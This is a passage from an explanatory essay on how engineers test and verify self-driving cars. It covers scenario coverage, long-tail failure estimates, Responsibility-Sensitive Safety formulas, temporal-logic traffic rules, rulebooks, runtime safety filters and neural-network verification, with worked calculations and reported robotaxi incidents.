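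The five values are also a simplification, because speed and distance vary continuously and each value stands for a range. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes testers who first cover combinations of ranges and then draw specific numbers from each range. Passing a test at 31 km/h is evidence of how the car will perform at 34 km/h only if it behaves consistently between those speeds.

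In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots for two properties. They call an autopilot rational if passing a difficult test means it will also pass easier versions. For example, a car that gets past a van safely with an oncoming vehicle 80 metres away should also manage it at 120 metres. They call an autopilot determinate if, after completing a manoeuvre from one starting point, it can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties. A learned policy could therefore pass at both ends of a range and fail in the middle, and no number of passed tests would rule that out.

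A coverage figure also depends on what it counts. Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,024 simulations of an autopilot and reported 100% coverage of five parameters, such as the car's speed and the angle at which a cyclist approaches. Their measure requires each value to occur at least once, in any combination. The longest list of values has nine entries, so nine well-chosen runs could have scored 100%. The parameters have 15,120 combinations, of which 1,024 runs can include at most 7%. (They also reported testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative if they identified the right ones.)

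*WM-Cov* (2026) counts pairs of values as well as single values, because driving failures often come from context and behaviour together. But one of its categories is the kind of failure, and the score can't drop for missing a kind that nobody has put in the taxonomy.

Most tests put one automated car among simulated humans. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri and Arcaini (2026) point out that these tests miss failures that arise from interactions between automated cars, and that adding more automated cars multiplies the combinations to test. A failure of this general type occurred during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars each behaved sensibly but together created a backlog of help requests.

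### Crossing the line

Crossing a solid line in the middle of the road is usually an offence, but it is right when a crash blocks the lane and a police officer waves traffic around it. Crossing the line to pass a school bus that has stopped in the lane with its stop arm out is wrong and dangerous. The car's path could be identical in both cases, so engineers cannot list bad manoeuvres and then search for them.

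Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example with a stop sign. If the sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around to "slow". Every object in these scenes is common in training data, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed to the ground.

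Some of the context a self-driving car needs is local. Koopman mentions the Pittsburgh Left, in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green, and the chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces. A car brought to Pittsburgh from Phoenix could obey every traffic law and still misjudge what other drivers were about to do.

Engineers could add "what is blocking the lane" and "who is holding the sign" to their features, so the importance of context is not a separate proof that listing is impossible. But each test now needs a verdict that takes the context into account. If a person spent one minute on each of the 300,000 tests, the verdicts would take 5,000 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. A program that produces the verdicts (an automatic test oracle) would be faster, but somebody would first have to write another list, of the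 contexts in which crossing the line is acceptable.

### Features nobody thought of

Both the 45 tests and the 300,000 depend on the 15 features being the right ones. Suppose a sixteenth feature matters, also with five values, and every test happens to use the same value of it. The tests then miss every pair that contains one of the other four values, which is 300 of the 3,000 pairs, but the engineers still report that they covered every pair.

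Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Few people would have listed clothing colour as a traffic feature beforehand, but the features that matter are those the network responds to, which nobody chose. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a car trained in summer encounters its first pedestrian in a hat.

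Computers can look for categories that people have missed. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) point out that a method based on preset tags cannot detect a scenario that no tag describes. They had a neural network sort three-second scenes from German motorways into as many as 253 categories. They then asked how many scenes a dataset needs before it probably includes every category.

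If a kind of scene makes up a fraction *p* of all scenes, the chance that it is missing from *n* independent scenes is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a kind that occurs once in 100,000 scenes, this gives 300,000 scenes, close to what the researchers found by simulation. For more common kinds, the number of categories made a big difference. At one in 1,000, they needed about 3,900 scenes with 64 categories and 35,800 with 253, because finer sorting produces categories that are rare themselves.

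Calling the result "complete" overstates it. A hundred thousand three-second scenes amount to about 83 hours of driving, or 5,000 miles at 60 mph, so a dataset could pass this check and lack everything that happens less than once in that distance. The recordings also contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so the network can identify an arrangement of vehicles that nobody had named, but not a hand signal.

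### Three kinds of list

Engineers do make lists, and they mostly have to choose where to get the entries. In 2007 NHTSA published a list, based on police-reported crashes, of 37 types of situation that occur just before a crash, such as a stopped vehicle ahead or a driver running a red light. It is an excellent record of how people crash, but it contains nothing specific to machines, such as a queue of cars waiting for remote agents. Because it is based on crashes, it also leaves out errors that don't cause one, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anybody.

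The final type in NHTSA's list is "other", and the rest are broad enough that few crashes fall under it. Broad categories make a list complete but less detailed. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives an extreme example with two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, which together cover everything. The category "a vehicle ahead that has stopped" can include both a van and a school bus, though they require opposite behaviour once the oncoming lane is clear.

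ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for testing automated driving on limited-access highways, builds scenarios from the structure of the driving task, separating difficulties of perception, traffic and vehicle control. For traffic, engineers combine the shape of the road, the car's own manoeuvre, and the positions and movements of surrounding vehicles. Another vehicle can be in only so many places and move in only so many ways, so engineers can argue that they have considered them all. That argument doesn't cover what the movements mean. A patrol car weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic can move in the same way as a bad driver. The standard also concentrates on reasonably foreseeable situations, which leaves open what a team should have foreseen.

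System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from decisions instead. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it to find accidents that can happen when every component works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. They consider four possibilities, shown here for the action of pulling out past the van:

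| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The car does not do it | It stays put while a fire engine waits behind it |
| The car does it | It pulls out as a person steps into the gap |
| Wrong time or order | It goes after the oncoming car has closed the gap |
| Wrong duration | It gives up halfway and stops in the oncoming lane |

STPA suits choice errors well. An analyst could easily have written "the car drives on while a school bus has its stop arm out", and then asked what might make the software do that. One plausible cause is that the software gives priority to getting out of the bus's way. STPA sorts unsafe control actions into only four types, but each type can have any number of examples, and the analysts have to think of them. STPA produces no probabilities, so it doesn't help a team with 500 entries decide which ones to work on.

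### A category for the unknown

ISO 21448 makes room for whatever the other lists leave out. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, which means hazards that arise although nothing has broken. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

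| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car copes, and engineers have checked | Engineers must reduce the risk |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | Engineers must find these, or show that they are rare enough |

Engineers search for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual trailer, that lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how they combine each condition with a driving situation to make a test. They reclassify a scenario from unknown to known when they discover it, and from hazardous to non-hazardous when they successfully fix the car's behaviour in it.

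The standard doesn't specify how many hazardous scenarios remain or how likely they are, but suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard therefore allows for an incomplete list, but requires engineers to estimate the risk from the scenarios it leaves out.

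Waymo's library of collision tests fits this approach. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo continually adds scenarios that its cars might reasonably encounter. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so Waymo does not use the results to estimate an overall crash rate.

A scenario's place in the table also depends on the software. A stopped school bus was a known scenario for Waymo, and its cars may have handled it well until the August 2025 release changed their predictions. The scenario then belonged in the hazardous column, but nobody at the company knew this for some weeks.

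### A billion miles and almost no improvement

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that "drive/fail/fix", the obvious way to fill in the unknown row, may never make a car safe enough. The method is to drive until the car fails, fix the failure and drive on. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman compares two imaginary cars that each have one dangerous surprise per million miles. A company drives each for a billion miles and fixes everything it finds.

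| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in a billion miles | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many | 1.01 million |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test. For car A, the same 100 problems each occur about ten times, and fixing them removes nearly all of the danger. For car B, almost every surprise is new, and the engineers' roughly 1,000 correct repairs make the car 1% better.

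A real car probably has both kinds of problem. If a few common problems caused half of the surprises and many rare ones like car B's caused the other half, fixing the common ones would double the distance between surprises to two million miles. The next few hundred repairs would raise it to only about 2.02 million. The early fixes would look to the company like rapid progress towards safety, with no sign of where that progress would stop.

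*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448. If the tail of rare scenarios is long enough, a company might not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown hazardous ones, even after dealing with every known one.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show which car resembles a real one. Koopman's slide about the distribution has a question mark in its title. A reader replying to *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay that defends the same conclusion, objects that possible failures can be numerous without being likely.

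Not every failure comes from a rare situation. Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi incidents, such as those with school buses, involve fairly common situations. Koopman now defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and holds that any mistake made without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. That seems too broad, because Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause before braking, and more recordings of pedestrians would not have removed it.

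### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company can find out whether it has car A or car B from its own failure records, without naming a single unseen failure. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 50 of the records are the only one of their kind. The probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about

$$\hat{P}(\text{new}) = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{50}{1000} = 5\%$$

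where *n* is the number of records and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

If 50 of 1,000 failure records are each the only one of their kind, a record drawn at random has a 5% chance of being a kind that doesn't appear among the other 999. The next real failure is in almost the same position as that record, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 5%. Simple proportions would give the wrong answer. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they divide all of the probability among kinds that have already occurred and leave none for the rest.

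For Koopman's car A, almost no kind of surprise would occur exactly once in 1,000 surprises, so the estimate would be close to zero. For car B, about 990 kinds would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be 99%. The estimate is also the share of the original failure rate that would remain if engineers perfectly fixed every kind they had seen and broke nothing. That share would be 5% in the first example and 99% for car B.

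Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, used the method on automated software testing, where a program feeds random inputs to another program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes through the code had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new route was about seven in a million. Twelve hours later it was below one in a million. A related formula estimates the number of unseen kinds. If *f*₂ kinds have occurred exactly twice, at least about

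$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

kinds are still missing. With 50 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice, that is about 62 more.

The 5% estimate is a share of failures, not miles. If the fleet has one failure per 100,000 miles, it will have a new kind of failure about every two million miles. The estimate doesn't measure how bad the new kinds will be, since it counts a car blocking a driveway the same as a car dragging someone along the road.

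It also depends on several assumptions:

- **The kinds stay fixed.** If "passed a school bus" is one kind, ten incidents count as ten of the same. If engineers separate them by street and time of day, they may count as ten new ones. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, worked with data from wearable sensors, and found that dividing 14 activities into 78 finer states sharply increased the share of the data with too few examples.
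- **The records are independent.** Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on one day. Counting them separately adds seven to *n* and nothing to *f*₁, which makes the unseen share look smaller than it is.
- **The company records all failures equally well.** If it notices crashes but not long waits, the estimate applies only to the failures it notices.
- **Future failures come from the same source as past ones.** The roads, the weather and the software must stay much the same.

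After a software update, the last of these no longer holds. The 1,000 records came from the old policy, and the new one has lost some of the old failures, has others at different rates, and may have some that the old one never had. Waymo's records from before August 2025, for example, could not have included the cases where its cars drove past a school bus because of a prediction error introduced that month. The company could start a new count after each update, but a good policy fails rarely, so there would probably be another update before it had enough records. Deliberately searching for failures in simulation would produce records faster, but the failures would not occur in the proportions found on the road.

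### Competence instead of a list

People learn to drive without being given a list of 30 billion situations. They pass a short test, and most then cope with situations it did not cover. A self-driving car might do the same if it learned to drive well in general, and then situations missing from the list would not matter much.

A human driver can avoid a hazard that is on no list by suspecting that something is wrong and slowing down, which is an easy way to gain time. Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. Driving between them would have caught the leash.

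Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise, but a car with more general skill might do better. Suppose car B's 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into 1,000 families of 100, and repairing one kind fixes its whole family. A billion miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million. How much a company gains from fixing failures therefore depends largely on how far each repair generalises, which engineers can measure by training on some versions of a failure and testing on versions they held back.

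The evidence so far is mixed at best. Koopman argues that extra training may not fix a problem at all, and cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Engineers also have to establish that a car is competent using a limited number of tests. An examiner can infer a lot about a human driver in half an hour, because people who manage a difficult junction rarely fail at an easy one. Li and colleagues found that this inference does not hold for most of the autopilots they tested. They also warn that an easy test may show nothing. If a car crosses a junction on a green light without changing speed, it may have judged the light correctly or it may have been driving recklessly, and the test result would be the same in both cases.

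A car can also have a good average without being competent. Mobileye's *driving the long tail* describes a failure that recurs across many variations of a rare scene. Because the scene is rare, the failure hardly affects the training score or the average time between failures, but the car may well fail when the scene occurs. Mobileye concludes that a car has to be safe across the range of scenarios and not just on average, which again requires some description of that range.

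General competence includes knowing when to slow down or ask for help. Koopman thinks human drivers do this fairly well, but learned systems do it badly because they tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Remote assistance partly makes up for this poor judgement, but only if the car recognises that it needs help. The Waymo car in Austin did, but the cars in May drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes.

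## Writing down correct driving as rules and proofs

Engineers who cannot list every way to drive badly can instead try to write down what good driving requires and check the car against it. A rule such as "leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes" applies to any vehicle ahead, including types not yet invented. If the rule is precise enough, engineers can sometimes prove that a car obeying it will never cause a particular kind of crash.

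### The distance to the car ahead

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash. It does not aim for one that is never in a crash, because a car with vehicles on all sides cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay off the road. RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

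The first rule can be written as a formula. Suppose the car ahead, travelling at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The car behind, travelling at $v_r$, takes time ρ to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops.

While it is still reacting, the car behind covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. Stopping from a speed *v* at a braking rate *b* takes a distance of $v^2/2b$. The smallest safe gap is the total distance the car behind needs, minus the distance the car ahead covers before it stops:

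$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The formula assumes that the car behind brakes more gently, so once the two speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars are stationary. It is therefore enough to compare where the two cars stop.

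Take two cars at 20 metres per second (45 mph), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s² by the car ahead:

| Distance in metres | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Covered while reacting | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| Covered while braking from 21 m/s | 55.13 | 36.75 |
| Covered by the car ahead | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| **Safe gap** | **40.4** | **22.0** |

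RSS also specifies what the car must do when the gap becomes smaller than the formula allows. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than the assumed rate. It must then brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start moving.

The proof is by induction. The gap was safe just before it became too small, so the formula guarantees that the required braking ends without a collision. When the braking ends, the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. A car can do this calculation separately for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

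### The tradeoff inside the parameters

The proof is equally valid for a gap of 40.4 metres and a gap of 22.0 metres, because each follows from its own assumption about the follower's brakes. If all cars are five metres long, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour at this speed with the larger gap and about 2,670 with the smaller one. But if the road is wet and a car keeping the smaller gap can brake at only 4 m/s², the assumption about its brakes is false, and it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 metres per second (27 mph) even though the proof is valid.

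The safe gap also depends on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a follower that keeps the 40.4-metre gap and brakes at 4 m/s² hits it at about 6 metres per second. Engineers could assume harder braking, or even that the car ahead stops instantly, as if it had hit a wall. An instant stop would require a gap of 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such driving "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They want regulators to set the parameters.

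Like the weights in a driving objective, these RSS parameters affect how much progress a car gives up to avoid risk. Weights adjust that tradeoff gradually, while an RSS parameter sets a sharp cutoff between behaviour the car must always be ready for and behaviour it may ignore completely.

In the stopped van example, whether three seconds was enough depends on how hard the oncoming driver is assumed to brake. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, RSS requires enough distance for both to stop. The oncoming car is 37.5 metres from the van when the self-driving car finishes passing. Suppose the self-driving car is moving at 5 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before for both cars. With an assumed braking rate of 3 m/s² for the oncoming car, the required distance is 42.6 metres, so the self-driving car should have waited. If the assumed rate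 is 4 m/s², the required distance falls to 35.0 metres and the self-driving car may go.

### Traffic law as formulas

A car can pass a stopped school bus, enter a closed lane or drive into floodwater while keeping a safe distance from everyone. To cover the rest of traffic law, researchers use temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Its operators include G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes translations of German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on road traffic, including the rules on following distance and overtaking.

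*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides the translation of traffic law into two steps. Codification turns the wording of a law into a logical sentence, and concretization defines each term in measurable quantities. The second step is often more contentious. Almost anyone would agree that a car should not impede traffic, but the software needs a specific number of seconds after which a stationary car counts as impeding it.

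Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a version that handles measurements and time limits. The 22-metre gap can be written as

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}\big(\text{behind}(t) \Rightarrow d(t) \ge 22\big)$$

In words, whenever the car is behind another vehicle in its lane during the next three seconds, the gap *d* must be at least 22 metres.

STL also gives a robustness score, which measures how comfortably a trajectory satisfies a rule or how badly it breaks it. For the condition *d* ≥ 22, the score at each moment is *d* − 22, and "always" takes the lowest score. Suppose the car is behind another vehicle throughout, and the gap at one-second intervals is 30, 26, 21 and 24 metres. Then

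$$\text{robustness} = \min(8,\,4,\,-1,\,2) = -1$$

so the car breaks the rule by one metre at its worst moment.

Now suppose the gap fell to 21 metres because another driver cut in. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts exceptions into the "if" part of a rule. Here engineers could add "and the vehicle ahead has not cut in during the last half second". The rule then does not apply at the third moment, so the score rises to 2 even though the car drove the same way.

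Taking the worst moment is only one way to score a rule, and it gives a car that comes a metre too close for an instant the same score as one that stays a metre too close for the whole journey. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, wrote scores for 19 driving objectives and found that such details can change which trajectory ranks higher. To score leaving the road, they started with the area of the car outside the permitted region. That area stops growing once the whole car is outside, no matter how far it goes, so they added a term for distance.

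*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that the usual scores also ignore how vehicles move. Two cars might both be half a metre inside a lane boundary while only one is drifting towards it, and a score based on position would be the same for both. The paper instead uses the probability that the car will satisfy the condition in the near future. This score is more informative, but it depends on a prediction.

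### Ranking rules instead of adding costs

A blocked lane can make it impossible for a car to obey every rule, because the car must leave the lane to move forward. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule assigns a number to a possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A rulebook ranks the rules by importance.

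In a fully ranked rulebook, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first. A less important rule matters only if the trajectories tie on every rule above it.

A car that has stopped for a school bus might have these two options, with invented figures:

| Rule | Stay stopped | Drive past |
|---|---|---|
| Metres driven past a stopped school bus | 0 | 12 |
| Seconds spent impeding traffic | 40 | 0 |

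The car drives past the bus if the rule against impeding traffic ranks higher, and stays where it is if the school bus rule does, even if the 40 seconds were 400. With a weighted sum, a long enough delay could make the car drive past. For example, if one metre past the bus carries the same penalty as ten seconds of impeding traffic, the car drives on once the predicted delay exceeds two minutes.

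The ranking also protects the car against some errors elsewhere. Before Waymo's school bus recall, faulty predictions made cars calculate that they were in the way. When the bus rule ranks highest, a false entry of 40 seconds in the second row has no effect. A false entry in the first row still has one, as when the remote agent in Austin told a car that a bus had no active signals.

Strict ranking works badly when people want a compromise. Chang and colleagues give the example of the Tesla that entered the oncoming side of the road to avoid a puddle, putting comfort ahead of lane position. A car that always ranks comfort higher will cross the road to avoid a slight bump, while one that always ranks lane position higher will drive through any puddle, however uncomfortable, even when the road is empty.

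Measuring violations very precisely creates another problem. If the top rule is to minimize the probability of a collision, two trajectories will almost never tie, and a difference of one in a billion will override every lower rule. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) round each violation to one of a limited number of levels, then pack the levels into a single number with the most important rule in the leading digits. In decimal form, a trajectory with levels 0, 4 and 7 would score 047 and beat one with levels 1, 0 and 0, which would score 100. An ordinary optimizer can then find the trajectory with the lowest score. Engineers still have to choose a tradeoff, because the rounding determines which differences in safety are too small to matter.

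Censi and colleagues also let engineers leave some rules unranked. In one of their examples, a car can pass an obstacle closely without leaving its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. The car stays in its lane if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the boundary if clearance ranks higher. If neither outranks the other, the rulebook allows both and the developers decide. Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the important priorities.

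Such a debate might be difficult. Another of their examples puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that someone else causes. The car therefore hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That may be sensible in the case they describe, but applied strictly, the same ranking would make the car accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that was its own.

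### Everywhere another car could be

The rules so far score one trajectory at a time, but other drivers can do many things. Reachability analysis calculates every position that another vehicle could reach under stated limits, and checks whether the self-driving car's plan stays clear of all of them.

Suppose the oncoming car is 100 metres from the van, travelling at 12.5 m/s, and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it will have travelled between 8.5 and 13.5 metres. After five seconds, when the self-driving car finishes passing the van, the oncoming car will have travelled between 9.8 metres, if it braked to a stop, and 87.5 metres, if it accelerated throughout. It could therefore be only 12.5 metres from the van, compared with 37.5 metres at a steady speed.

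To get that close, the driver would have to reach 22.5 metres per second (50 mph), which is unlikely on an ordinary street. Engineers can shrink the set of possible positions by assuming that nobody exceeds a certain speed, but then the guarantee does not cover anyone who does. Without such limits, the possible positions soon fill the road and the self-driving car never goes.

The calculation is also slow, because vehicles steer as well as accelerate and the car must repeat it as the scene changes. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate the sets faster and reported little loss of accuracy. But even a small error can invalidate the safety guarantee if the estimated set leaves out a position the vehicle could reach. An error that makes the set slightly too large only makes the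 car more cautious.

### A filter around a learned policy

A runtime safety filter is a simple program that checks each action a neural network proposes before the car carries it out. It lets acceptable actions through and replaces the others, usually with braking, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network itself. The onboard collision checks at Waymo and Zoox work on a similar principle.

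In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) show how to base a filter on a proof. Their example is a car driving straight towards a fixed obstacle. The car may accelerate only if it could still stop before the obstacle after accelerating for a full reaction time. Otherwise it must brake. With the figures from the first RSS calculation (20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s²), the car may accelerate only when it is more than 65.4 metres away. RSS gives the same distance for the gap to a car that stops instantly.

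A theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, can confirm that a car obeying this condition never reaches the obstacle. Engineers then restrict a learned policy to the actions the condition permits. The guarantee holds whichever of these actions the policy chooses, both during and after training.

The safety proof holds only while the car moves as the equations predict. Fulton and Platzer therefore add a second monitor, which compares the predicted motion with sensor measurements. The two might differ on ice, for example, if the car slows less than expected. Their algorithm then stops restricting the policy to the model's list of safe actions, because the model was wrong about the car's motion, and rewards the policy for returning to conditions that the model describes. In experiments the system returned to those conditions quickly, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

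In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) looked for situations in which a learned policy would eventually crash but a correction could still return the car to safety. Their method changes the policy's output only in those situations, then returns control to the policy. In simulated city driving, it reduced safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved the policy's normal performance. The method's guarantee covers only disturbances from which the car can recover.

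A filter also needs a safe alternative to switch to. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, suggest that a fallback controller could break minor rules to satisfy critical ones, for example by parking in a no-parking zone. But a fallback is also a driving policy, so it can go wrong too. Cruise's car dragged a woman along the road while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer.

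### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a neural network directly. Fremont and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. The 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* still finds formal verification of end-to-end driving much less developed than benchmark testing.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) studies four small networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 artificial neurons, in the CARLA simulator. The networks turned camera images into steering commands while a separate controller kept the car at 20 mph. For each of two roads, the researchers trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

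At points along each route, they took a clear image and an image of the same view in, say, fog. They then defined every blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Bound propagation passes this whole range of images through the network's layers and calculates a range that must contain the steering command. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, but never narrower. One such calculation covered 133 points on an urban road, with any strength of fog at each. Testing every combination of just ten fog strengths per point would take 10¹³³ drives.

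The researchers allowed an average steering change of about 0.84 degrees. Held for 1.85 seconds, an error of that size would use up the 67 centimetres between the side of the car and the edge of its lane. They compared the calculations with simulated drives in fog, at night and in low sun:

| | Car stayed in its lane | Car left its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Steering change provably within the limit | 5 cases | 0 cases |
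| No such proof | 2 cases | 5 cases |

In the two cases where the car stayed in its lane but no proof showed that it would, the steering could exceed the limit only if the strength of the fog or darkness changed from point to point in an unfavourable pattern that no single drive in the simulator could produce.

The five successes are encouraging, but the researchers proved a limit on average steering changes, not that the car would stay in its lane. In two of the failures, the network trained only on clear conditions left the lane on every lap of the urban road, even though its average steering changes were only 69% of the limit in full fog and 37% in full low sun. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the changes exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, which is a good reason to test more than the extremes. However, this does not explain why the car failed at full strength, where the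 calculated change was within the limit.

These networks only steer, so none of the proofs covers yielding to another driver or passing a van. A proof about those choices would also require a specification of when the car should go.

### Provably safe, given the assumptions

In a 2024 essay, *proveably safe self driving cars*, David Manheim argued that engineers could combine several of these methods. A formally verified operating system would run the car's software, standard engineering would establish how often sensors fail, RSS would define responsible driving, and a provable filter would restrict the neural network. Manheim was replying to critics who thought proofs could not be useful in messy physical settings, and he did not propose this as a solution to AI safety in general.

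Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, welcomed the essay and asked for more. He listed ten ways that malicious people or AI systems could profit from controlling self-driving cars, including murder for hire, theft of deliveries and blocking roads. He thinks manufacturers should model the software, hardware, traffic and society together, and provide certificates that a computer can check.

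Manheim replied that formal guarantees could cover some of these harms. For instance, a car could refuse to start if someone had tampered with its software. But a car cannot be responsible for every crime someone uses it for, and Manheim warned that requiring a system to prevent all harm leads towards the claim that "the only safe AI is a universal dictator". The two mostly agreed about methods but disagreed about how much a car's safety should include. Blocked roads are a hard case for Manheim's narrower definition, because a stationary car can satisfy RSS. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets even though nobody had attacked them.

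Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would need to reliably detect anything unfamiliar. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers could reduce the assumptions. Manheim accepted the point and changed the essay's title.

Another commenter, Oliver, objected to a sentence saying that cars following RSS would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A slippery road could cause a crash even with perfect sensors, as the wet-road calculation above shows. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for cases such as pedestrians jumping out. The correction was necessary, but it makes the guarantee depend on a definition of blame. A third commenter asked who causes the crash if a car slides on ice that the city should have cleared.

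Another objection was that a filter must either restrict the car so much that it drives badly or allow actions that nobody has proved safe. Manheim thought this was too pessimistic, since many RSS rules require little more than limiting speed. Manheim is right about following another car, but passing the van fits the objection better, because the filter can permit it only by assuming something about the oncoming driver.

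### When the assumptions fail

Mobileye aims for a driving policy that never causes a crash, and it treats perception errors separately. Some of these errors are easy to include in the rules. If the car may overestimate the gap to another vehicle by up to two metres, it can keep 24 metres instead of 22. But extra distance does not help if the car has not detected the other vehicle at all.

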